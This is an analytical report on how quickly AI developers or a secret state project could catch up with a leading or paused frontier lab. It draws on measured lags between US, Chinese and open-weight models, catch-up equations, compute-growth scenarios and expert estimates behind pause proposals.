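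DeepSeek and xAI reached similar levels within a month of each other with very different amounts of compute. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index and took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. xAI's Grok 3 scores 138.7 and took nearly 90 times as many. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek because the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI tested, unlike R1, had no training in step-by-step reasoning. But the March 2025 update of DeepSeek's V3, which also lacked that training, came within about two points of Grok 3 with a hundredth of the compute. Required compute is the most important assumption in a breakout calculation, and the amounts these two developers used differed by a factor of around 100.

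### Moonshot's climb and Meta's second attempt

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, started in March 2023, the same month as xAI, but took much longer to get close to the frontier. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best model from any Chinese developer when it came out in November 2025, but still trailed the leading American models. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, 44 months after the company started.

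Moonshot caught up using modest training runs, at least until early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored almost ten points above Grok 3, which was 11 months older and had used 60 times as much compute.

Meta's experience shows that money and chips are not enough to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg had said the company would own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and its open-weight Llama models had been among the best available. In April 2025 it released two versions of Llama 4. The stronger one, Maverick, scored 132.7 on Epoch AI's index, a level American rivals had passed between June and September 2024. It was about four points behind DeepSeek's latest V3 and 11 behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but then held it back.

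Training Maverick took an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which 100,000 H100s could do in less than a day, so a shortage of chips can't explain the result. Meta's response suggests its managers blamed people and methods. In June 2025 it set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, paying some of them enormous sums.

Nine months later, in April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1. The best model available then, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, and Anthropic and OpenAI had passed Muse Spark's level only two months earlier. Meta has not published the model's training compute, so a larger run may account for part of the gain. Still, nine months is a useful figure for how long catching up takes an actor that already has chips, data and software and can hire the people it lacks. For an actor whose 100,000 chips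 are already running, the calculation gives 13 months instead of 20. That looks slightly pessimistic compared with Meta's nine months, though the actor in the calculation has no previous models to build on.

### How far behind the followers are now

There are few such histories, and researchers have much more data on calendar lag. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one index point as equal. By this measure, China lagged the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025.

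To compare open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI uses a looser rule. It resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. An open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule produces the four-month average lag for January to May 2026. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months.

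The longer figure fits the scores better. Open models trailed by eight points on average in that period, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to rise eight points.

The lag is also hard to measure because developers release models every few months, so the frontier rises in steps. A follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the higher-scoring model understates the lag and counting from the lower-scoring one overstates it. Raschka counts from the first released model with an equal or higher score, which gives short lags. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the leader's and follower's scores and compare the lines. CAISI (2026) takes this approach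 in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and gets one of the longest recent lags.

Estimates also vary by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model's overall ability to that of an American model released six months earlier, but its cyberattack skills to those of one released only four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures a later Z.ai model using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

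| Follower | Date | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Best open-weight model | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber only | Autumn 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Raschka | 64 days at release |
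| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Raschka | 175 days at release |

A follower's lag is at a low point when it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days.

The long-run trend is unclear. The gap between the United States and China peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. In December 2025 it was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed o3. Open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in the period up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, before Moonshot's releases reduced the lag again. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. After DeepSeek V4's release, CFR suggested that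 the true gap may be widening because American companies now use AI to speed up their own research. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against a widening gap, at least for released models.

Some comparisons give a percentage instead of a time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), but this is weak evidence of how far apart they are in time. On the three mathematics tests that CAISI used, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so those tests barely distinguished two models that were many months apart overall.

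### Why a short lag can go with a long breakout time

A follower's lag behind the frontier is much too short as an estimate of breakout time for an actor starting from scratch, mainly because the followers had already been at work for years. Z.ai's founders started the company in 2019 and released their first GLM language model in March 2021. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and Z.ai matched it six months later with GLM-5.2, but by then Z.ai had been building language models for more than five years.

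Followers also learn from the leaders' papers and products. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, and The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models too. How much this helped is disputed. The lag is again too short an estimate for an actor that had lost access to the leaders' models or was trying to match a system nobody outside the company could use, but it needs no correction for an actor that could learn from the leaders in the same way.

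A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training improved by six index points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. The same eight-point gap is a lag of seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. When leaders speed up, a follower's lag in months can shrink even as it falls further behind in ability.

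Other features of the data make the lag an overestimate of how long matching the frontier would take. A company trying to keep up with the frontier spends part of its research budget on the model after next and uses many of its chips to serve customers. An actor that wanted only to match one fixed system could devote its whole research budget and all its chips to that. Chinese developers have also had fewer and worse chips than they wanted, a constraint that would matter less to an actor that could buy freely or had stockpiled hardware. Finally, followers may reach a given level some time before they release a model that outsiders can test.

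These errors could roughly cancel out for an actor near the frontier, but they clearly don't for a newcomer. xAI had excellent staff and almost unlimited money, but it still needed 17 months to pass GPT-4, at a time when the best Chinese models were at most 14 months behind.

### Private tests, unreleased models and missing failures

Most measured lags come from public benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests how much this matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance and includes unpublished tests, it was level with GPT-5, then eight months old. The widest gaps were on tasks DeepSeek had not reported. On one unpublished test, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro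 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind.

Kimi K3 was similarly uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Yet it trailed by only about three months on a general index, so the lag on a dangerous ability may be much longer than the lag on a general score.

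Comparing release dates also understates the gap, because frontier developers have models they haven't yet released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a lag measured from the release is four months shorter than one measured from the announcement. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. The first Chinese model to beat it came 14 months after that release, or 21 months after training finished. Followers hold models back too, but nearly all the leading Chinese developers publish their weights and have had commercial reasons to do so quickly.

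That could change. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China has good reason to conceal a breakthrough until it is complete, and that the United States might not learn of it until one or two years later. The paper argues from incentives and offers no evidence that such a system exists. But a secret project would be missing from all of these measurements, which would make the followers look further behind than they were.

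Finally, the data cover only the followers that did well. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns in the lead. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each had the leading Chinese or open-weight model at some point in the year to November 2026. The lag of whichever developer is ahead at the time is therefore shorter than the typical lag of any one developer. It is the right figure for estimating how soon some Chinese developer will match a given model, but it underestimates the lag for a country with a single project.

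Developers that give up leave even less evidence of how long catching up takes. Inflection AI started in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion, and said in March 2024 that its latest model came close to GPT-4. Within weeks Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and the company stopped competing at the frontier. Its two years of work can't be compared directly with xAI's 17 months because nobody can know how much longer Inflection would have needed.

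## Mathematical models of catching a paused leader

xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta were all chasing a frontier that kept moving. No leading developer has stopped for long enough to show how quickly its rivals would draw level, so any estimate of catch-up time after a pause has to come from a model. Gan gives the most detailed one.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

In the simplest version, the follower's own research moves it forward at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed:

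dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The quantity G + a/δ therefore decays at the constant rate δ. If G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, the gap t months later is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Setting G(t) = 0 gives e^(δT*) = 1 + δG₀/a, and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) ÷ δ

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at speed a + δG₀, so the lead, measured in months, was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). If s is the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion, dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves a formula that depends only on s:

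catch-up time ÷ lead = −ln(1 − s) ÷ s

Suppose the lead is six months and diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is then ln(5) ÷ 0.8, or about two, so the follower needs about 12 months. The next table shows the gap over that year.

| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with before the halt | Share of progress from diffusion |
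|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 13% | 30% | 34% |
| 12 | About 0% | 20% | About 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By then it has almost nothing left to copy and is progressing at a fifth of its earlier speed.

A follower that had copied nothing would keep its speed, so catching up would take exactly as long as the lead. The next table applies the formula to a three-month lead and to a seven-month lead, which was the United States' average lead over China from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI.

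| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time with a 3-month lead | Catch-up time with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 20% | 3.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 9.7 months |
| 80% | 6.0 months | 14.1 months |
| 90% | 7.7 months | 17.9 months |

Nobody has measured the diffusion share. Gan infers it from an assumed catch-up time of 12 months, which gives a share of 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. Interconnects' view that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3 suggests a lower share for at least one of the top followers, although distillation is only one way to learn from a leader.

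The same equations apply to a leader that slows down without stopping. If it advances at speed v, the gap settles at (v − a) ÷ δ, so the follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. In the worked case, a leader moving at half its former speed would stay ahead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink towards 38% of its original size. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need about seven months, instead of 12, to catch up.

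### How growing compute shortens the time

In Gan's full model, the follower's research can speed up. Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the chips doubles the speed. That exponent of 0.5 is close to the 0.45 that Tadepalli uses for R&D compute. Research also gets faster as the AI doing part of it improves. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is pausing.

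Both sides pause when the leader has an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74. Catching up takes less time after a longer wait because the follower has more chips. The capability gap is the same in all three cases, so an inspector who looked only at the two countries' models would not detect that the catch-up time had shortened.

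Compute matters even more when the follower relies less on copying. Gan keeps the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed but replaces diffusion with the follower's own research. Squaring the follower's relative research speed gives the compute it would need if it used its chips as well as the leader does.

| Diffusion share | Compute, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
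|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The last row is slightly different, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would have been gaining on it before the pause. Without diffusion, the catch-up time has an exact formula:

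T = ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) ÷ κ) ÷ γ

Here L is the lag in months, d is how long the pause has lasted, κ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half the growth rate of compute. With L = 6, d = 0, κ = 1 and γ = 0.058, the catch-up time is 4.4 months. This is shorter than the lag because the follower now has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

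The follower in the main example looks too weak to represent China, because its own research is worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what the United States would have if it held 72% of Epoch AI's world total. That share is closest to the 18% row, where catching up takes 7.6 months. The comparison is crude, since both countries use many of their chips for other work and Chinese developers often get less out of theirs. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would have to use it very badly for it to be worth less than 2%.

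### How fast compute would really grow

Six months is a realistic doubling time for a leading AI company's compute but a fast one for the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which amounts to doubling about every six months. The world's stock only tripled in 2025, and the capacity of the chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

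A few companies can't increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for long. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's AI compute quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the total grew much faster.

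Catch-up time depends on how fast the follower's compute grows during the pause, which could be quite different from how fast the leader's grew before it. The next table varies only the follower's growth rate and keeps the other numbers from Gan's main example. The first row is Gan's, and the others are calculated from the same equations.

| Growth of the follower's compute during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
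|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Doubles every 9 months | 12.9 months | 10.3 months | 8.0 months |
| None | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months |

The difference between six and nine months hardly matters at the start of a pause, but after two years it adds more than two months to the catch-up time. If the follower's chip stock didn't grow, its catch-up time would not shrink. Freezing the stock helps much less against a follower with as much compute as the leader, which would still need only about five months to catch up.

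Gan treats compute growth as given, although a pause would probably change it. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train better models with them. Or they might keep buying chips to serve customers, and a government could later turn those chips over to a secret project.

### What else changes the result

Gan also weakens the follower in several ways, each time measuring from the start of the pause.

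| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months |

These changes differ in size, so the table doesn't show that security matters more than chip controls. In the constant-speed version, when the catch-up time is twice the lead, a 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in own research each add about 0.6 months. A government would need large cuts to make the catch-up time much longer, and Gan doesn't estimate what they would cost or whether they are feasible.

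In an appendix, Gan doubles the time a leader at full speed needs to go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming the top human experts, from 18 months to 36. Gan then refits the model to the same lag and catch-up time. The follower still needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and two years into the pause it needs 5.80 months instead of 5.74.

The length of this period hardly matters because the follower has to cover only about 6% of the capability scale to catch up. AI becomes ten times as useful for research over the whole scale, but only about 14% more useful over that 6%. The calculation therefore barely tests what would happen if AI greatly accelerated research during the catch-up. A pause at a higher level of capability would be a harder case.

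A follower can catch up with a paused leader and still lose. In another of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it. The follower then has nobody to learn from and advances at 13% of the speed the leader would manage with the same AI. The leader resumes in month 36 and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. How much a temporary lead matters depends on what the follower could do with its AI while ahead, which this part of the model doesn't cover.

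### What Gan's model can't tell us

The 12-month starting figure is an input from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, so the useful results are the relative ones, such as how much sooner a follower with more chips would catch up. If catching up at the start of a pause actually took six months, the estimates for later dates would also be too long.

A single capability scale also can't represent a follower that is close to the leader in one subject and far behind in another, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the wider economy. They point out that the narrow abilities could improve ever faster while the broad ones did not, for example because good data on practical tasks were scarce. A follower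 might then quickly match the leader's ability to do AI research but take much longer to match it elsewhere, so a single catch-up time can't describe both.

The model also treats the follower's progress as continuous, whereas developers improve their systems through training runs that last weeks or months. For a follower with as much compute as the leader, it gives a catch-up time of 1.2 months after a two-year pause, which is shorter than a single 100-day run. The follower could shorten the run by using more chips, or continue training an existing model, but it would still need time to prepare and test the result. The model's shortest catch-up times are therefore probably too short.

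Gan's follower starts close behind the leader, so the model doesn't suit an actor starting from scratch. The equations make diffusion proportional to the gap, so an actor that is further behind learns faster. In the worked case, doubling the gap lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to only 16.5, and a gap ten times as large takes 28 months. A newcomer with no experienced staff couldn't absorb the leader's methods ten times as fast as a company that already trains large models.

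### If better methods depend on experiments

Gan's follower can go on improving at a steady speed even if its chip stock is frozen. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker are more pessimistic about such an actor in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much progress responds to that compute, and β is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate for long enough, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Their result that halving compute growth also halves the growth of AI's time horizon follows from this.

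OpenAI's own spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown means that AI that succeeds half the time on tasks taking a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These forecasts are for a company at the frontier, but the same equations suggest how an actor with few chips would fare.

Suppose one developer has a tenth as much experimental compute as another, both developers' compute grows at the same rate, and neither copies anything. In the long run, the smaller developer's methods are (1/10)^(λ/β) times as efficient as its rival's. In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. At that value, the smaller developer's methods would be about a ninth as efficient. If it also had a tenth as much compute for training, its final training run would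 have about a ninetieth of its rival's effective compute.

That calculation assumes that researchers' labour is never the constraint. The appendix adds labour and gives it about two thirds of the weight. If the two developers had equally large and capable staffs, the smaller one's methods would then be about half as efficient as its rival's, and its final run would be worth about a twentieth as much. Either way, a small developer has a strong reason to copy. Gan's main example is such a follower, which has little research capacity and gets most of its progress from someone else's research.

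A frozen chip stock would slow the improvement in methods but not immediately stop it. For example, suppose β = 1 and methods initially improve threefold a year. If experimental compute grew fast enough to sustain that rate, methods would be nine times as efficient after two years. If experimental compute stayed fixed, they would be only 3.2 times as efficient, because each further improvement would be harder to find. With experimental compute fixed, an actor that started its final run after two years would therefore need almost a third of the original compute instead of a ninth.

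The data behind the model are very uncertain. The same paper's estimate that methods improve 3.5-fold a year has a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The paper also contains some evidence that extra training compute extends the time horizon less and less as models grow. Allowing for this lengthens the delay in reaching AI that can do week-long tasks from two years to seven.

### If software progress feeds on itself

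In the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, better AI does not speed up the search for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop in which more efficient methods produce more capable AI, which then finds the next improvements sooner. They ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity of two, for example, means that a 1% increase in one quantity raises another by 2%. Progress accelerates by itself if

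(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is how fast methods have improved relative to the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about one, since both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and set the last term at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product exceeds one only if each point makes AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents launched.

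If each point makes research 9% more productive, those 4.5 points make it about 50% more productive, but productivity would have to double to keep progress at the same pace. With fixed staff and chips, progress would slow down, though less than it would without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it is a weak basis for predicting when the feedback might cross that threshold.

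If the feedback crossed the threshold, an actor with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving its methods at an increasing rate. Gan's model includes some feedback from capability to research, but this feedback adds very little over the short distance the follower has to cover. In that case, a catch-up time based on the model could be much too long, particularly if the pause began when AI already did most of the research.

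Having few chips could still hold the actor back, because AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute, using two versions of a model. In the baseline version, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so an actor could make up for missing chips with more or better AI labour. In the other version, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with frontier models, they are strong complements, so extra labour is of little use without more chips.

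*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is close to the second case. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't settle how well an actor with few chips would do.

Past data don't settle it either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and methods improved together for years, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more chips. It also lists ways an actor might make progress with fewer chips: predicting large-scale results more accurately from small experiments, making each experiment cheaper, or finding improvements that need no experiments. Capable AI might help with all three.

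The feedback could also produce a burst of progress that then stalls. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, AI speeds up work on one part of the training process but not on another that is equally necessary. Once the first part is very efficient, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the second, so improving the first further saves almost nothing. If chips already run at half their maximum efficiency, for instance, better code can at most double their output. A follower only a few months behind might catch up during such a burst, but one years behind would probably stall first.

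Companies could test directly how far labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead.

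## Expert judgement and scenario estimates

Mathematical models of catch-up need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much of a follower's progress comes from copying, so someone has to estimate them using judgement. Some of these numbers are secret. OpenAI's researchers probably have a good idea which of their experiments a rival could have skipped, but the company has no reason to publish a list. Others depend on events that haven't happened. For example, even the best-informed people can only forecast how fast Chinese developers would progress if American ones stopped.

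### Which inputs rest on judgement

| Input | Why outsiders can't measure it | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments a follower could skip | Developers keep their failures private | Research staff at frontier developers |
| Share of a follower's progress that comes from the leader | It requires a comparison with a world without the leader | The follower's own staff, in part |
| How fast methods would improve during a pause | No pause has happened | Nobody |
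| How much AI speeds up research | The best data are internal, and compute grows at the same time | Developers and auditors with access |
| Chips that no inspector has counted | Their owners have reason to hide them | Intelligence services, in part |

How much a judgement matters depends on the actor. Experts could reasonably put the ratio of R&D compute to final-run compute at two to ten. In the two-actor example, this range gives a breakout time of 17 to 24.5 months for the larger actor and 28 to 104 months for the smaller one. An analyst with time for only a few interviews should therefore ask about experiments if the actor is short of chips, and otherwise about hiring and construction.

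The experts also have to answer the same question. If some picture the best Chinese company and others picture a national project that pools everyone's chips, their answers will differ even if they agree on the facts.

### What "expert-vetted" can mean

A report might describe an estimate as expert-vetted because experts supplied some of the numbers, checked a model's assumptions, or commented on a draft. These kinds of involvement give very different levels of assurance.

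The AI Futures Project polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly research responds to extra compute for experiments. Drawing on interviews and surveys, the team has modelled ten times more experimental compute as multiplying research effort by about 2.5. The researchers gave their views on this one input, which doesn't imply that they endorse the forecasts the team makes with it.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is a completed review form for a model that simulates how quickly AI could transform research and the economy. The reviewer had to summarise the model's approach and state which parts of the report they had read. They had read the summaries, a mathematical description and two technical sections in depth, tried the interactive version, and skimmed the rest. That is a normal amount of reading for a long report, but reviewers rarely disclose it. The disclosure lets readers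 see which assumptions a second person examined closely.

Comments on a draft are the weakest form of vetting, because readers usually can't tell what the commenters looked at. The AI Futures Project thanks four people for feedback in the article that contains its catch-up estimate. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-wrote the group's scenarios.

Named outside experts do not seem to have reviewed the assumptions behind any published estimate of AI breakout time. The AI Futures Project comes closest with *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that draws on conversations with experts at the main American AI companies, tabletop exercises, and discussions with policymakers and national security specialists. Such conversations can improve a scenario even if no one outside the team has checked a particular number. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra of the catch-up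 model. This may catch mathematical errors, but it can't show that a 12-month catch-up time was the right starting assumption.

### A lead of months and a year to catch up

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months and that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

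The lead is consistent with the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured. The year is harder to assess because the team gave neither a calculation nor a range. The team had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals that include the figure, and described them as less thought-through than *AI 2040*.

In the constant-speed model of catch-up, a lead of four to eight months means a catch-up time of eight to 16 months if diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. If the share is anywhere from 50% to 90%, the range widens to 5.5 to 20 months. A year is a sensible central guess, but a government that relied on having a full year could have only about six months.

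Gan's main example starts from the team's figures, so it can't confirm them. Its result of 8.61 months after a one-year pause also looks too precise for a starting point of "approximately a year".

Some analysts think a lead in months is the wrong thing to estimate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so Parrack expects this advantage to increasingly speed up American progress. Parrack also considers how the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its chips and the United States couldn't. The nine-to-one ratio is uncertain. ChinaTalk's central estimate, which includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, implies a ratio closer to five to one.

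### How much a shortage of compute slows research

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go about six times more slowly with a tenth as much R&D compute (Larsen, 2026). The 80% interval is 3.5 to eight times. The estimate appears in *Plan A*, a list of research questions left open by *AI 2040*.

The estimate depends on λ and β from the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which measure how strongly progress responds to experimental compute and how quickly improvements become harder to find. A developer with a tenth of the compute loses in two ways. It runs fewer experiments, and it also needs better methods than its rival had at the same level of capability, because it has fewer operations to train with. Those better methods are harder to find. Once progress settles into a steady pattern, the two effects combine to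 give

slowdown = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

If improvements never became harder to find, β would be zero and the slowdown would be 10^λ, which is just the reduction in research effort. If they became harder to find very quickly, the slowdown would approach ten. The next table varies β and holds λ at 0.4, so a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 2.5.

| β | Slowdown from ten times less compute |
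|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times |
| 1.7 | 6.0 times |
| 5 | 7.9 times |

The team varied several parameters together in a simulation, so its interval doesn't come from β alone. Still, the table shows how much disagreement about research an interval can include even when it looks fairly narrow. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

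In the AI Futures Project's example, as in Gan's, a full-speed intelligence explosion takes 18 months. Taking six times as long would mean nine years, and the ends of the interval would give about five and 12 years. All three estimates may be too short, because the sixfold figure compares two developers whose chip stocks are both frozen, whereas a developer at full speed would keep adding chips.

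The slowdown applies to a developer that has to make its own discoveries, so multiplying a catch-up time by six would be a mistake. The same formula can still help check whether the team's estimates are consistent. It implies that a country with a ninth of the leader's compute that copied nothing would advance about five and a half times more slowly than the leader. That country would need almost three years to cover six months of the leader's progress, yet the team expects China to do it in about a year.

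The estimates are compatible if Chinese developers get most of their progress from American work, as the team believes. But Chinese developers could also be keeping up because compute matters less than the sixfold figure implies. The small training runs behind DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models are some evidence for this. If so, a halt in the United States would slow China less, and the estimate of a year would be too long.

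### What a secret project could do

In Plan A, the agreement at the centre of *AI 2040*, the United States and China slow AI development together from 2029. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes an 80% interval in which a secret Chinese project could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the agreement began. The estimate assumes that the United States enforces the agreement competently but has no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project.

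In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the team gives the secret project about 500,000. The next table applies the assumptions of the two-actor example to a project whose chips are already running. The two targets are 10^26 operations and 10^28 operations, which is about ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

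| Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Breakout time, 10^26 FLOP run | Breakout time, 10^28 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 12–13 months | 20 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 12 months | 8 years |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 12 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 12 months | 1.7 years |

At the lower target, the project's position in the interval makes almost no difference, because research and testing take most of the year and even 200,000 chips can do the final run in about two weeks. At the higher target, the project could take anywhere from under two years to two decades, depending on where it falls in the interval. An estimate of hidden chips is therefore of little use for predicting breakout time until someone specifies the frontier that the project has to match.

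A reader of the proposal raised a related objection. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, as the reader assumed, 1.5 million H100s could in principle run more than a million such brains, which sounds like plenty for a dangerous project. Someone on the project's side replied that the other developers would have far more chips. The disagreement is partly about which quantity matters. A project's share of the world's compute affects how far it falls behind a moving frontier, but whether it can reach a fixed level depends only on how many chips it has itself.

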